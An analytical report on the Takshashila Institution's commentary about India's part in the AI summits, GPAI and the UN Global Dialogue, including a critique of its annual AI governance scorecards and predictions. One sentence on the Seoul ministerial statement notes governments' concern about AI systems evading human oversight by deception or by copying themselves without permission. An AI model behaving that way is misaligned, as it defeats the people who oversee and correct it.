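# The Takshashila Institution on India's Role in Global AI Governance and AI Summits

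## Takshashila and the international forums it writes about

The Takshashila Institution is a public policy research and teaching centre in Bengaluru, India. Its researchers write about technology and strategy from an Indian point of view, and several follow the meetings where governments try to agree on how to govern artificial intelligence. India has taken part in nearly all of these meetings. It signed a document at each of the four AI summits between 2023 and 2026 and hosted the latest one. In 2024 it chaired the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), an older and smaller group of governments. In July 2026 it sent a minister to Geneva for the first UN Global Dialogue on AI governance.

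The term "Global South" appears often in writing about these meetings. It is a loose name for the developing countries of Asia, Africa, Latin America and the Pacific, but usage varies and no treaty lists the countries it covers. The South Centre's *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) opens by calling AI "first and foremost a development issue" for the Global South. It then treats the Global South and "developing and least-developed countries" as the same group, as most diplomats do.

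A binding commitment is one that a state is legally obliged to keep, usually because it has ratified a treaty. A declaration is voluntary, so a government that ignores one breaks no law. All four AI summits ended in voluntary declarations or statements. The Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025) lists the EU's endorsement of the Paris summit's outcome under "Approval of an NBI", the EU's abbreviation for a non-binding instrument.

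### The institution and its authors

In *Welcome to Takshashila*, the institution describes itself as independent, non-partisan and non-profit, and says it argues for the values of "freedom, openness, tolerance, pluralism and responsible citizenship". Much of its work is teaching. It runs certificate and postgraduate courses in public policy and counts about 10,000 alumni.

It is harder to establish who pays for the research. In *Support Takshashila*, the institution asks for donations to help students who cannot afford its courses, but it names no existing donors. One backer, Rohini Nilekani Philanthropies, lists the institution as a "current" part of its portfolio in *The Takshashila Institution*.

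Most of the institution's AI work comes from its High-Tech Geopolitics Programme, chaired by deputy director Pranay Kotasthane. The Takshashila Institution's *High-Tech Geopolitics Programme* gives its aim as studying the geopolitics of technology "from an Indian national interest perspective". The institution claims independence from parties and government, but it does not claim to be neutral about India's interests, and its advice on AI summits is about what India should want from them. The programme also covers semiconductors, critical minerals, open-source technology and advanced computing.

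Bharath Reddy, an associate fellow, is Takshashila's most frequent author on AI governance. According to the institution's profile, *Bharath Reddy*, he spent 12 years as a telecommunications engineer writing software for 4G base stations before turning to policy. One of the group's early works was a discussion document on AI governance. According to *Bharath Reddy* from CASI, a centre for the study of India at the University of Pennsylvania, he wrote it with Nitin Pai (Takshashila's co-founder and director), Satya Shoova Sahu, Rijesh Panicker and Sridhar Krishna.

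The Takshashila Institution's *High Tech Geopolitics* dates the first annual State of AI Governance report to April 2025. The report's byline lists Arindam Goswami and Anwesha Sen alongside Reddy, Panicker and Krishna. Goswami is an engineer too, and according to an older set of staff biographies, also titled *High-Tech Geopolitics Programme*, he ran backend engineering at the streaming service SonyLIV until shortly before he joined. Shobhankita Reddy has also written on AI governance for Takshashila, but the programme's current team list does not include her.

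### The four AI summits

The summits have no charter or permanent secretariat. Each host sets its own agenda, and the name has changed with the agenda, from the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park to the AI Seoul Summit, the AI Action Summit in Paris and the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi.

| Summit | Host | Main themes | Main document | Who signed | India's part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 1–2 November 2023 | UK | Safety of the most capable models | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China | Signed |
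| Seoul, 21–22 May 2024 | South Korea, with the UK as co-chair | Safety, innovation, inclusivity | Seoul Declaration (leaders); Seoul Ministerial Statement | Leaders: 10 countries and the EU. Ministers: 27 countries and the EU. China: neither | Signed the ministerial statement only |
| Paris, 10–11 February 2025 | France | Access, public-interest AI, jobs, energy | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable AI for People and the Planet | About 60 signatories, including China and the EU; not the US or UK | Co-chaired and signed |
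| New Delhi, 16–20 February 2026 | India | Access to AI resources, growth, skills | New Delhi Declaration | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agency, including the US, China and UK | Hosted and signed |

The Bletchley meeting was about "frontier" AI, general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced of the day. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the UK government published, the signatories saw "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm" in such models and were most worried about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation. They agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to write risk-based policies at home, while accepting that national approaches might differ. They also welcomed policies to help developing countries build their own AI capacity, but gave this only a couple of sentences in a long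 text.

At Seoul, leaders and ministers signed separate documents, both reproduced by Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The leaders' declaration came from a small group of mostly rich countries and had an annex on cooperation in safety science, including among AI safety institutes, the public bodies that some governments had begun to create to research and test advanced models. India was not in that group, but its minister signed the longer ministerial statement the next day, which is more specific about dangers than any other summit text. The ministers described two capabilities that could pose severe risks: helping non-state actors make or use chemical or biological weapons, and evading human oversight, for example through deception or by a system copying itself without permission. They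 planned to identify thresholds at which such risks would become severe and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit in France, but the Paris statement, nine months later, contains no thresholds.

India's role grew in Paris, where it co-chaired the summit with France. Abhishek Singh of India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology and the French diplomat Henri Verdier led the preparatory working group on AI governance. Their *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance* reports that 29 states, 6 international organisations, 7 technology companies and 10 civil society groups took part over seven months.

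The office of the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published the final Paris statement with its list of signatories, which includes China, India and the EU but not the United States or the United Kingdom. Reuters reported that Washington gave no immediate reason for not signing, and that a spokesperson for Keir Starmer, the British prime minister, said Britain signs only what is in its national interest. According to HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI*, British officials also thought the text had little substance on global governance.

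Counts of the Paris signatories differ. The Canadian list has 60 entries: 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission. Climate Action gave 63 and HCAMag 64. Late additions probably explain most of the difference, but nobody disputes the two absences.

The Paris statement differs considerably in substance from Bletchley. Its first priority is wider access to AI "to reduce digital divides", and it also covers market concentration, jobs and AI's energy use. One short paragraph addresses safety, commending the two earlier summits and noting the resulting voluntary commitments.

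Nolan (2026) noted in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* that the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi was the first of the series in the Global South. Sources differ on when it ended. *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026), from the Indian public broadcaster's News On AIR, gives 20 February, while Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* (2026) gives 21 February. The declaration is dated 19 February.

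India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) has published the full text. Its seven themes, which the Indian hosts called "Chakras", are:

- wider access to AI resources
- economic growth and social good
- secure and trusted AI
- AI in science
- access for social empowerment
- human capital, meaning skills and retraining
- resilient and energy-efficient systems

Under each theme, the signatories "take note of" or "recognize" some voluntary product, such as the Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI (a framework for spreading access to basic AI resources) or the Trusted AI Commons (a shared collection of technical tools, benchmarks and good practice). The text is only a few pages long and uses the word "voluntary" ten times, but never uses the word "safety". The closest passage is about "secure, trustworthy and robust AI" and endorses industry-led voluntary measures, among other things.

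The list of endorsers grew after the meeting. News On AIR reported 88 on 21 February. Three days later the news agency IANS, in *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026), reported 91, after Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined. The ministry now lists 92, the newest being Colombia. They are 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. The list includes the United States and Britain, which did not sign in Paris, as well as China, Russia, Ukraine, Iran and Israel. Nigeria, South Africa and Thailand signed in Paris but are not on the New Delhi list.

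### The Global Partnership on AI

GPAI is older than the summits and has formal members, dues and a work programme. According to the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*, it began in 2020 with fifteen founding members, including India, to promote responsible development and use of AI. Its work is based on the AI Principles that the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy market economies, adopted in 2019. Its members are governments, but a network of more than 500 specialists does much of the research.

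India was GPAI's "incoming support chair" in 2023, under Japan, and lead chair for 2024. Prime Minister Narendra Modi opened the GPAI summit in New Delhi on 12 December 2023, when GPAI had 29 members, according to Digital India's *Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence*. The next day ministers approved GPAI's *2023 Ministerial Declaration* (2023). In it they supported India's plan to promote fair access to computing power, datasets and algorithms, made sustainable agriculture a new priority, and promised to seek more members among low- and middle-income countries. They also promised to strengthen GPAI's "independent and unique identity".

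Ministers met again in New Delhi seven months later, on 3 and 4 July 2024, with India still chairing GPAI. They announced what GPAI (2024) called an "integrated partnership" with the OECD. All OECD members and GPAI countries would belong to it on an equal footing, under the GPAI name. New members would need the consent of every existing one, and the two organisations' expert groups would merge. The name evidently caused some confusion, because GPAI's Belgrade declaration (2024), issued at the next summit that December, confirmed it as official "to remove any ongoing uncertainty".

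The merger brought membership to 44 countries, of which the OECD lists only six as non-OECD countries: Argentina, Brazil, India, Serbia, Senegal and Singapore. Malta and Saudi Arabia joined in February 2026. China is not a member, and Senegal is the only African member. To join, a country must adhere to the OECD's recommendation on AI, show a record of promoting responsible AI, be able to nominate experts, and pay €20,000 a year.

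GPAI's ministerial council met in New Delhi on 20 February 2026, alongside the AI Impact Summit. India's electronics and IT ministry hosted the meeting, and Singapore and South Korea co-chaired it. The projects GPAI (2026) listed afterwards are mostly tools and evidence: a tracker of national AI policies, live data on computing capacity, analysis of AI agents, and contributions to the New Delhi Declaration's Trusted AI Commons.

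### The United Nations track

UN Secretary-General António Guterres appointed a group of experts, the High-level Advisory Body on AI, in October 2023. The leaders at Seoul wrote that they looked forward to its final report. That report came out in September 2024 and recommended, among other things, an international scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue among governments. UN member states took up both ideas the same month in the Global Digital Compact, part of a wider agreement called the Pact for the Future, and the signatories in Paris reaffirmed them. General Assembly Resolution 79/325 then set up the panel and the dialogue in August 2025.

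The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses evidence about AI and its effects. The UN Global Dialogue is a meeting where participants discuss how to respond. It is open to every member state, as well as to companies, researchers and civil society.

The first session of the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. In *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), the European Union's delegate called it the first meeting of all UN members dedicated to AI governance. Guterres said at the opening that the Dialogue "gives every country a seat at the table", according to ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026). None of the summits or GPAI meetings had included every country.

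Kirti Vardhan Singh, India's minister of state for external affairs, spoke on the second day. According to IANS's *India remains committed to shape safe AI future* (2026), he argued that AI governance should preserve human oversight, uphold human rights and prevent misuse, and said the New Delhi summit reflected these principles. The New Delhi Declaration does not mention "human oversight" or "human rights", so he may have meant the wider proceedings. He said countries of the Global South must close their "glaring capacity gaps" before they can participate meaningfully in governing AI. He also said the discussion belonged at the United Nations, which he called the foremost place for building global consensus, and urged delegates to treat the Dialogue as a forum for making decisions.

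IAS Parliament's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), a briefing for Indian civil service exam candidates, lists four groups of issues on the Dialogue's agenda: social and economic effects, the gap in AI capacity between countries, safe and trustworthy AI, and human rights. According to the briefing, the second session will be held in New York in May 2027.

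## What the annual reports measure, predict and find

Takshashila's longest-running work on AI governance is its annual comparison of what governments, companies and international forums are doing about AI. Reddy, Panicker and colleagues (2025) ended *State of AI Governance, 2024* with 11 predictions for the coming year. Ten months later, Goswami, Reddy and colleagues (2026) updated the comparison in *State of AI Governance, 2025*, graded those predictions and made 15 new ones. Both editions are essentially slide decks, with many facts in bullet points and little argument.

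### How the authors score countries

The authors compare the United States, the EU, China and India, which they chose for their influence on how AI develops, spreads and comes under regulation. They score each from 0 to 10 on five criteria:

- **Transparency and accountability:** how far the rules try to secure disclosure, testing, licensing, penalties and ways to complain
- **Promotion of innovation:** funding for AI infrastructure, restrictions on who can enter the market, training, and the maturity of research
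- **Geopolitical considerations:** how far policy secures a country's own access to chips and other inputs, and denies them to rivals
- **Societal wellbeing:** protection from the harms of AI, and lower environmental costs
- **State capacity to govern:** the money, institutions and skilled staff available to enforce the rules

The authors admit to "some subjectivity" in the scores but think they are still useful. The subjectivity is considerable, because the authors do not define what a 3 or a 7 means on any criterion or explain how they settled disagreements. The criteria also measure different kinds of things. Transparency concerns what the rules are meant to do, while innovation includes the maturity of a country's research, which may have little to do with its AI policy. A single policy can also count twice, as India's subsidised computing does under innovation and geopolitics.

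The 2024 edition also scored eight companies, including Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. The 2025 edition dropped those scores because the companies' approaches vary in ways that are "hard to measure". That worry is reasonable, but it applies at least as strongly to the American and Chinese states, whose scores were kept. Comparing scores across years is also risky. Rijesh Panicker and Adya Madhavan left the byline and Shobhankita Reddy joined it, so a country's score could change even if its policy did not.

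Other assessments of India rest on broader evidence. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index draws on dozens of sources, including LinkedIn and the Pew Research Center, according to ThePrint. Outsiders can trace its figures, which they cannot do with scores from a panel of colleagues, though counts of researchers and skills reveal little about the quality of a country's rules. UNESCO's readiness assessment of India drew on consultations with more than 600 people, according to Digital Watch's *AI Readiness Assessment Report highlights India's progress and gaps in ethical AI*, but UNESCO developed it with the government's IndiaAI Mission. Takshashila's reports at least have no government partner. Their scores are best treated as shorthand for their reasoning, which readers can check against the laws and budgets the reports cite.

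### The reasons behind India's scores

The scores appear only in a chart, but the text explains them. It attributes India's score to a mixture of generous public spending and weak obligations.

On transparency, Goswami and colleagues describe a system of voluntary guidelines and existing laws with light enforcement. There are exceptions, such as a new rule requiring labels on AI-generated content. On societal wellbeing, they find voluntary frameworks for health and finance but no comprehensive law covering risks such as bias or misinformation.

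The spending comes mainly from the IndiaAI Mission, a five-year programme worth ₹10,372 crore (about $1.25 billion). The government has set aside 44% of that for computing. Private suppliers provide the GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models, and the mission subsidises their use by start-ups, researchers and students. The 2024 edition put the total at 18,693 GPUs and the 2025 edition at 38,000. PIB, the Indian government's press office, gives a price of ₹65 an hour, less than a dollar.

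Under geopolitics, the authors see dependence on foreign chips as India's main weakness. In 2025 they worried about the US AI Diffusion Framework, an export rule that could have restricted India's access to chips and advanced models. The Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025, before it took effect. In the 2025 edition, the authors still write that US-led export controls limit India's access to the best chips, but they do not name the controls. They list India's responses as domestic GPU clusters, investment in chip factories and plans to join Pax Silica, a semiconductor supply-chain initiative.

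State capacity changed most between the editions. In April 2025 India had only draft AI governance guidelines, and the authors were unsure how the government would implement them. The final guidelines created an AI Governance Group and provided for an AI Safety Institute to test systems and develop standards. The authors describe the institute as established on one page and proposed on another. They also note that the new arrangements have no dedicated enforcement funding.

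### What the authors find about international forums

Takshashila's researchers think that forums such as the AI summits and GPAI draw attention to social concerns that governments neglect at home. These forums could also bring national rules closer together, which would make things simpler for multinational technology companies. But most of them produce no binding commitments, and their declarations often lack full support.

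The reports became more critical of the forums between editions. In April 2025 Reddy and colleagues wrote in their summary that the forums help to "drive convergence in AI governance efforts". The February 2026 summary says that they "mostly serve as spaces to share concerns instead of making real changes". The later view may well be right, but the authors offer hardly any new evidence for it. Their one example of weak support is the Paris summit of February 2025, which they had already used in the 2024 edition. The main additions are entries on two bodies outside diplomacy that the authors think are gaining momentum: a US government consortium on AI safety with over 280 members, and the Frontier Model Forum, through which leading AI companies share safety information.

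They reused most of the remaining text, including the slip "refusing refused", and some of it was out of date:

- **Summits:** They count three AI summits. The 2025 edition came out on 17 February 2026, the second day of the New Delhi summit.
- **The UN Advisory Body:** They write that the UN Secretary-General "is convening" it. The body had delivered its final report seven months before even the 2024 edition appeared.
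- **New UN bodies:** The section on forums does not mention the UN Scientific Panel or name the UN Global Dialogue, although the General Assembly had already set up both.

The annual report on 2025 leaves out a summit held in February 2026. That would be reasonable if the report kept strictly to the calendar year, but it includes a document that the AI company Anthropic published in January 2026.

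The summaries of both editions also wrongly state that the US and the EU refused to sign the Paris declaration. The entry on the summits correctly names the US and the UK. The web version of the Takshashila Institution's *State of AI Governance, 2025* contains the same contradiction. The finding still holds, since two major powers did not sign, but many readers will look only at the summary and conclude that the EU rejected a text it signed.

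A more serious gap is that neither edition's section on forums mentions the Council of Europe's 2024 Framework Convention on AI. Global Network Initiative's *MAP AI Literature Review* lists it as the first legally binding international treaty on AI. The treaty is consistent with the authors' statement that "most" gatherings lack binding commitments, but it shows that some governments will accept binding rules on AI, which raises the question of why the summits have not produced any. A July 2026 essay that builds on the 2025 report discusses the weakness of global rules at more length.

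### How the 2025 predictions fared

The authors gave each prediction a confidence level, which they define only as how likely they think it is to prove accurate in the coming year. This is how they marked the first 11:

| Prediction, April 2025 | Original confidence | Authors' verdict, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Rules triggered by the computing power used in training lose relevance | High | Partly right |
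| Investment in sovereign cloud infrastructure grows | High | Right |
| China and the EU keep promoting open models; DeepSeek and Mistral stay open | High | Right |
| India's subsidised computing is underused | High | Wrong |
| Governments put innovation ahead of accountability | Moderate | Right |
| US chip restrictions on China do not escalate | Moderate | Partly right |
| US federal rules on AI safety and bias weaken; private firms take over safety | Moderate | Right |
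| A few companies withhold AI products from the EU | Moderate | Right |
| The US Diffusion Framework does not stop state-of-the-art Chinese models | Moderate | Partly right |
| India's regulators focus on harmful content | Moderate | Right |
| Company AI governance grows; "Chief Responsible AI Officer" becomes a new role | Moderate | Partly right |

That makes six right, four partly right and one wrong. Eleven predictions are far too few to tell whether the authors know when they are likely to be right. In the scorecard, two of the five high-confidence predictions (40%) came fully true, against four of the six moderate ones (67%). But the scorecard labels the prediction about US chip restrictions high-confidence, while the original PDF and the web version of Takshashila Institution's *State of AI Governance, 2024* both label it moderate. Restoring that one label removes most of the gap, with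 two of four high-confidence predictions (50%) and four of seven moderate ones (57%) fully true.

Some of the verdicts look generous. The authors count the prediction about US federal safety rules as right partly because President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI. But he did that in January 2025, and Reddy and colleagues had already reported it in the document that made the prediction. Other evidence is new, such as a July 2025 plan to remove references to diversity from a federal framework for managing AI risk. The second half of the prediction, that private firms would drive AI safety by the end of the year, was less accurate. The authors write in their 2025 summary that individual US states "took over as main regulators".

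The report also grades its prediction about company governance too generously. It marks the prediction "partly right", but says that regulation stayed tentative and the new job title did not catch on, so little of it came true. It also marks the prediction about Chinese models "partly right" while saying that US labs develop all frontier models. The export rule in that prediction never took effect, so it could not have stopped anything.

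They are more candid about their prediction on US chip restrictions. They had expected no escalation, reasoning that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had made owning the newest chips less important. Restrictions did ease, but the authors concede that this was mainly because of diplomacy and trade.

### The prediction they marked wrong

The Takshashila Institution may have judged its own prediction about India's subsidised computing too harshly. It had predicted that the computing would go underused because too few applicants would qualify for the subsidy and the application process would be slow. In February 2026 it declared this prediction wrong. Suppliers were offering 38,000 GPUs, and the mission had allocated over ₹1,200 crore to more than 300 users.

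Neither figure measures use. Two weeks later, telecomlive's *Underused GPUs raise questions about IndiaAI capacity build-out* (2026) reported that only a fifth of the GPUs available through the mission's portal were in use. A fifth of 38,000 is 7,600, less than half of the 18,693 GPUs in the 2024 edition, so the rapid growth in supply cannot fully explain the low usage.

The reported causes only partly match the authors' reasoning. telecomlive blamed long deployment times, slow allocation and the tight finances of the companies using the chips. Slow allocation is close to the bureaucratic friction the authors expected. Tight finances are a different problem, because a company can qualify for the subsidy and still be unable to pay its own share, which veda.ng, citing *The Economic Times*, puts at about 60% of the cost.

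The mission also appears to have spent far less than it was allocated. Its total spending was about ₹19 crore in 2024–25, according to ThePrint, and ₹256 crore in the next financial year up to December 2025, according to *IT committee flags funding cuts and delays*. The two sums together are less than a quarter of the ₹1,200 crore that the authors cite for computing alone.

In July 2026, Outlook Respawn's *India's GPU Rental Market Grows as AI Compute Access Lags* still listed access barriers and low utilisation among the programme's difficulties. Meanwhile, the government has kept raising its targets. Digital India's *India to Add 20,000 GPUs Beyond Existing 38,000* records that the IT minister promised another 20,000 GPUs on the day the 2025 edition came out. Arindam Goswami, the edition's first-named author, may since have changed his mind about what to measure. In October 2026 he published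 an article headlined "India should stop counting its AI chips and start asking for results", which is listed on the Takshashila Institution's page of recent work, *Artificial Intelligence*.

Grading their own predictions is still better than never revisiting them, and few readers would have noticed if the authors had dropped the list. The scorecard shows what they expected and how they explain their misses, but it can't establish how accurate they are, because they didn't define in advance what would count as correct and no outsider graded the predictions. Several predictions also described trends already under way, so a forecaster who assumed that existing trends would continue might have scored about as well.

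### What the authors predict for 2026

The new list has nine high-confidence predictions, five moderate and one low. Three concern India. The authors are highly confident that foreign companies will set up data centres there to serve clients worldwide, and that developers will keep building apps and Indian-language models that few people adopt. They are moderately confident that India will get better at collecting and preparing data for AI.

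Some of the 15 predictions will be easy to check, such as the one that Chinese labs will continue to dominate the leaderboards for open-weight models (those whose trained parameters anyone can download). Others are almost certain to come true, such as "continued pressure" from companies to weaken the EU's AI Act. The low-confidence prediction, that US enforcement of a law against non-consensual intimate images will be inconsistent, is hard to score. If low confidence means that inconsistent enforcement is thought unlikely, it is unclear which outcome should count as a success.

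None of the 26 predictions in the two editions is about a summit, GPAI or the United Nations, so the scorecard provides no evidence of how well the authors judge international forums. They could have tested their judgment on the New Delhi summit, which was under way when they published, or on the first UN Global Dialogue, due that July. Predictions for New Delhi based on their finding about forums would have had mixed results. The summit produced no binding commitment, as they would have expected, but the United States, Britain and China all signed its declaration.

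## How Takshashila authors judged particular meetings

Individual Takshashila researchers have also occasionally written about these meetings under their own names. The institution does not appear to have published a separate piece on the Bletchley summit, the Seoul summit or GPAI's meetings. Its authors seem more interested in chips. In January 2025, the month before the Paris summit, Ashwin Prasad Rao and Satya Sahu published two analyses of the US AI Diffusion Framework in Technopolitik, Takshashila's technology newsletter. One was about whether India could still get more than 50,000 advanced GPUs.

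### A national-interest paper between two meetings

Takshashila published its first long paper on AI governance on 25 November 2023, about three weeks after Bletchley and less than three weeks before GPAI ministers met in New Delhi. In *A Pathway to AI Governance*, Reddy, Pai and colleagues (2023) observed that global efforts were mostly about ethics and safety, and chose instead to look at AI "from a national interest perspective".

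They divide the AI industry into four stages (data, computation, models and applications) and ask what would serve five values at each stage: human flourishing, democracy, competition, planetary sustainability and a "stable global order". Much of the paper is about competition. Google, for example, has its own chips, data, models and apps, and a rival that lacks any one of these will struggle against it.

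Reddy and colleagues use the heading "stable global order" to mean safeguarding a state's own interests while the world order changes. They think relations between states often follow "amoral realism", and they worry that military AI could shift the balance of power towards an adversary. They recommend that a country have several suppliers for the building blocks of AI. They propose no treaty or forum under this heading, and no chapter of the paper is about international institutions. The paper would therefore have given an Indian diplomat preparing for the GPAI meeting little guidance on what to ask for.

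Most of their advice is about domestic policy. They want a market in which people decide who may use their personal data, modelled on a consent system that Indian banks and insurers already use. They also want public computing clusters for the armed forces, government, industry and academia. Two of their proposals involve other countries' work. They say governments should give grants to important open-source AI projects, including foreign ones, and should manage risk with something like the framework from NIST, the US standards agency. India could do both without waiting for an international agreement.

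The paper also contains a short box headed "AI Hype and Doomerism", which says that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk had called for regulation by "hyping speculative existential threats", and that other experts see market power and a lack of accountability as the real risks. The box does not mention the Bletchley Declaration, although India had just signed it and it treated such threats as serious. The paper's suspicion of Altman's and Musk's motives is reasonable, since regulation can protect companies that are already ahead, but those motives tell us little about how dangerous the models are.

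Sahu, Panicker and Bharath Reddy discussed the paper in *A Pathway to AI Governance* (2023), an episode of Takshashila's podcast All Things Policy, released six days before the GPAI summit opened. Reddy and colleagues published a second version of the paper in June 2024, the month after the Seoul summit, and kept the national-interest framing.

### Paris: advice to a co-chair and a "quiet success"

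On 11 February 2025, the second day of the Paris summit, the Indian news site Firstpost published advice to India as co-chair. *Paris AI Summit* (Goswami, 2025) argued that India could become an important voice on AI because it has built and run digital public infrastructure on a vast scale and has a skilled software workforce, and that France could contribute advanced research and experience of regulation. Goswami gave these as personal views.

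India had complained that no mechanism exists for arbitration over data that crosses borders, and Goswami wanted governments to set one up. He also wanted India to keep pressing for globally accepted terms and standards. To keep regulation "pragmatic and innovation-friendly", he proposed a working group of India, France and the EU, with Japan and Australia joining. He approved of French President Emmanuel Macron's plan to cut back European rules on AI.

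Goswami devotes most of the article to proposing joint projects in defence, space, medicine, renewable energy, city management, and finance for people without good access to banks. He argues most fully for a Franco-Indian fund for start-ups in the Global South. He reasons that private investors put too little into innovation because they bear the costs while the benefits spread widely, so governments should help finance it as well as regulate it. He does not say how large the fund should be or which projects should come first.

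His proposals also fit poorly with the role he wants India to play. He hopes India will bridge differences between the Global South and the West, but India would be the only Global South member of his working group. He also wants France and India to develop drones and surveillance systems to counterbalance China, though all three countries signed the Paris statement. States often compete in one field while cooperating in another, but anyone proposing that India lead on global rules should explain how it would do both.

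Goswami wrote before anyone could assess the outcome. Shobhankita Reddy assessed it soon afterwards in another Firstpost article, with a headline describing the summit as "a quiet success". In *Takeaways from the Paris AI Action Summit* (2025), a later episode of All Things Policy, Reddy and Rohan Pai discussed the results and why the United States and Britain had declined to sign. The episode notes include a link to Reddy's article but no explanation for the refusals, only a promise to interpret "the changing political winds in AI".

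Many observers were less pleased with Paris. Shrivastava, in *Paris AI Action Summit*, written for the think tank ORF America, thought the emphasis on action had displaced concrete agreement on safety. Galimberti (2025), in *Was the AI Summit in Paris a Missed Opportunity?*, had hoped for at least a modest focus on safety but heard speeches that "resembled more business pitches". The risk thresholds that ministers planned at Seoul never materialised in Paris, which supports their criticism.

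The Paris summit also had defenders. Jovan Kurbalija wrote a blog post on whether Paris was a diplomatic failure or a strategic success. According to CADE's *Paris AI Action Summit shifts focus to innovation, employment, and public good*, one of its main themes was the need to counterbalance large technology companies' power over AI policy. According to a similar article on eTrade for all, a UN-led partnership on digital trade, the missing American and British signatures could count as a diplomatic failure, but the summit was still a success because it brought "much-needed clarity" to the debate and moved it away from Bletchley's focus on risk.

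Much of this disagreement is about what the summits are for. Anyone who wants them to set limits on dangerous systems has good reason to call Paris a failure. It looks better to someone who cares most about competition, access and energy use, because the Paris statement covers all three. Two of these were also among the five values in the 2023 Takshashila paper. In *AI Action Summit in Paris*, Müller and Spielkamp expected the debate about AI's sustainability to last, and it lasted at least until the next summit, where energy efficiency was part of one of the seven themes. But a contributor to New America's *An Inside Look into the Paris AI Summit* (2025) criticized Paris on development rather than safety, and thought it had missed its chance to address global inequality.

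The American refusal is also a bigger problem for this second group than it may seem. Most leading AI companies are American, so a statement about access and market concentration will change little for them if their own government has rejected it.

It is also unclear how much India shaped the result. An article from the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, cited India's role as co-chair as proof that countries of the Global South were now "architects of the emerging AI order". But Tech Policy Press called Modi's opening address "extremely generic" and noted that even the Indian press had not covered how India's interests were represented. India helped lead the working group on governance and became host of the next summit, which is good evidence of its standing but weaker evidence that it influenced the text.

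### New Delhi: praise for a "broad and generic" text

Lokendra Sharma, who curates a series on technology scholarship for Takshashila's newsletter, assessed the AI Impact Summit on 23 February 2026 in *The India AI Impact Summit, Beyond the Headlines*. Sharma (2026) found the event "quite chaotic" but more open than earlier summits. Sharma briefly covered the week's controversies, including a Chinese robot dog, stolen exhibits and protests, and concentrated on the declaration.

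Sharma says that such declarations usually state the obvious, and that getting 89 parties to agree had made this one's seven themes "broad and generic". But Sharma thinks it matters more than usual, because AI models had just made astounding progress at entry-level work such as legal research and coding, and because a few mostly American labs had become too powerful. These are reasons to think the problem is urgent, but they don't show that a generic declaration does much about it.

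Sharma welcomes the range of endorsers, which includes major powers and pairs of enemies such as Israel and Iran. But Sharma also says that having more endorsers means weaker language, so the long list partly reflects how little the text requires of them. For example, the United States endorsed it even though White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios said during the summit that the country "totally rejects" global governance of AI, as ThePrint reported. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) suggests that these positions can be reconciled because Washington may support voluntary cooperation while opposing formal global structures. New Delhi was still more inclusive than Paris, but on terms that did not constrain the United States.

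Sharma also praises the declaration for its attention to open-source applications and the spread of AI, reasoning that countries gain most in the long run from using a general-purpose technology widely, even if cutting-edge research has benefits too. Goswami had cited a similar theory by the scholar Jeffrey Ding in his Paris article. Supporters of open source were also encouraged. Mozilla's *Behind the Velvet Rope* reports that people at Bletchley treated open-source AI as a security risk, but that there was "undeniable recognition" of its importance in New Delhi.

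Goswami and colleagues are less optimistic. In *State of AI Governance, 2025*, they forecast weak adoption of Indian apps and models. OpenUK's report on openness at the summit, *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), lists their report among those shared there. If the forecast is right, India needs users as well as access to AI resources, and the charter that Sharma welcomes is mainly about access.

Sharma does not discuss safety. Sinha's *India's AI Summit Could Prove to be New Delhi's Lost Opportunity* (2026) makes the declining attention to safety central to its judgment, arguing that the shift from safety and regulation towards innovation, already visible in Paris, had reached its "logical conclusion" in New Delhi. Brookings noticed the same shift, towards adoption and development. Sharma welcomes the new priorities, but a verdict on the summit should arguably mention that they displaced safety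 and regulation.

### Who gets a say at the summits

Sharma's other reason for praise is that the declaration supports "multistakeholderism", the principle from internet governance that companies, academics, engineers and civil society should help governments shape a technology. Critics doubt that the summits work this way. Before the New Delhi meeting, the AI Now Institute, an American research group, described them as typically invite-only. It added that the technology executives who turn them into "frenzied media events" ignore other forums on AI governance. After Paris, DFRLab's *At the AI Action Summit, bragging rights for hosts but limited opportunities* (2025) argued that direct engagement with stakeholders would have been more constructive. DFRLab is part of the Atlantic Council, which had published the much warmer view of India's role in Paris.

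An article in Tech Policy Press predicted that the New Delhi summit would be mostly spectacle and would put "the interests of power and profit" first, noting that some hotel rooms cost $6,000 a night. Such prices keep poorer organisations away, but they are not evidence of who influenced the declaration.

Sharma's remark about wider access is a fair answer to the complaint that summits are invite-only, but a weaker one to the complaint about influence, because people can attend hundreds of events without changing the official text. Casovan, in *Notes from the AI Governance Center*, took a fairly favourable view of the summit and its emphasis on cooperation and shared tools, but had hoped civil society would be included. Mozilla saw two camps, "the haves and the rest of us", and thought the gap between them was growing. Fortune (2026) judged the week "big on investment, thinner on binding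 commitments", a criticism similar to the complaint about business pitches a year earlier.

Civil society groups outnumbered companies in the working group on governance before the Paris summit, so critics can overstate how far the organisers shut them out. But only governments and intergovernmental bodies have endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, and Sharma gives no example of anyone else changing it. Goswami had suggested a more practical remedy in 2025. He wanted institutions, with seats for industry and civil society, to continue the work after Paris. Without such institutions, each host decides afresh whom to include.

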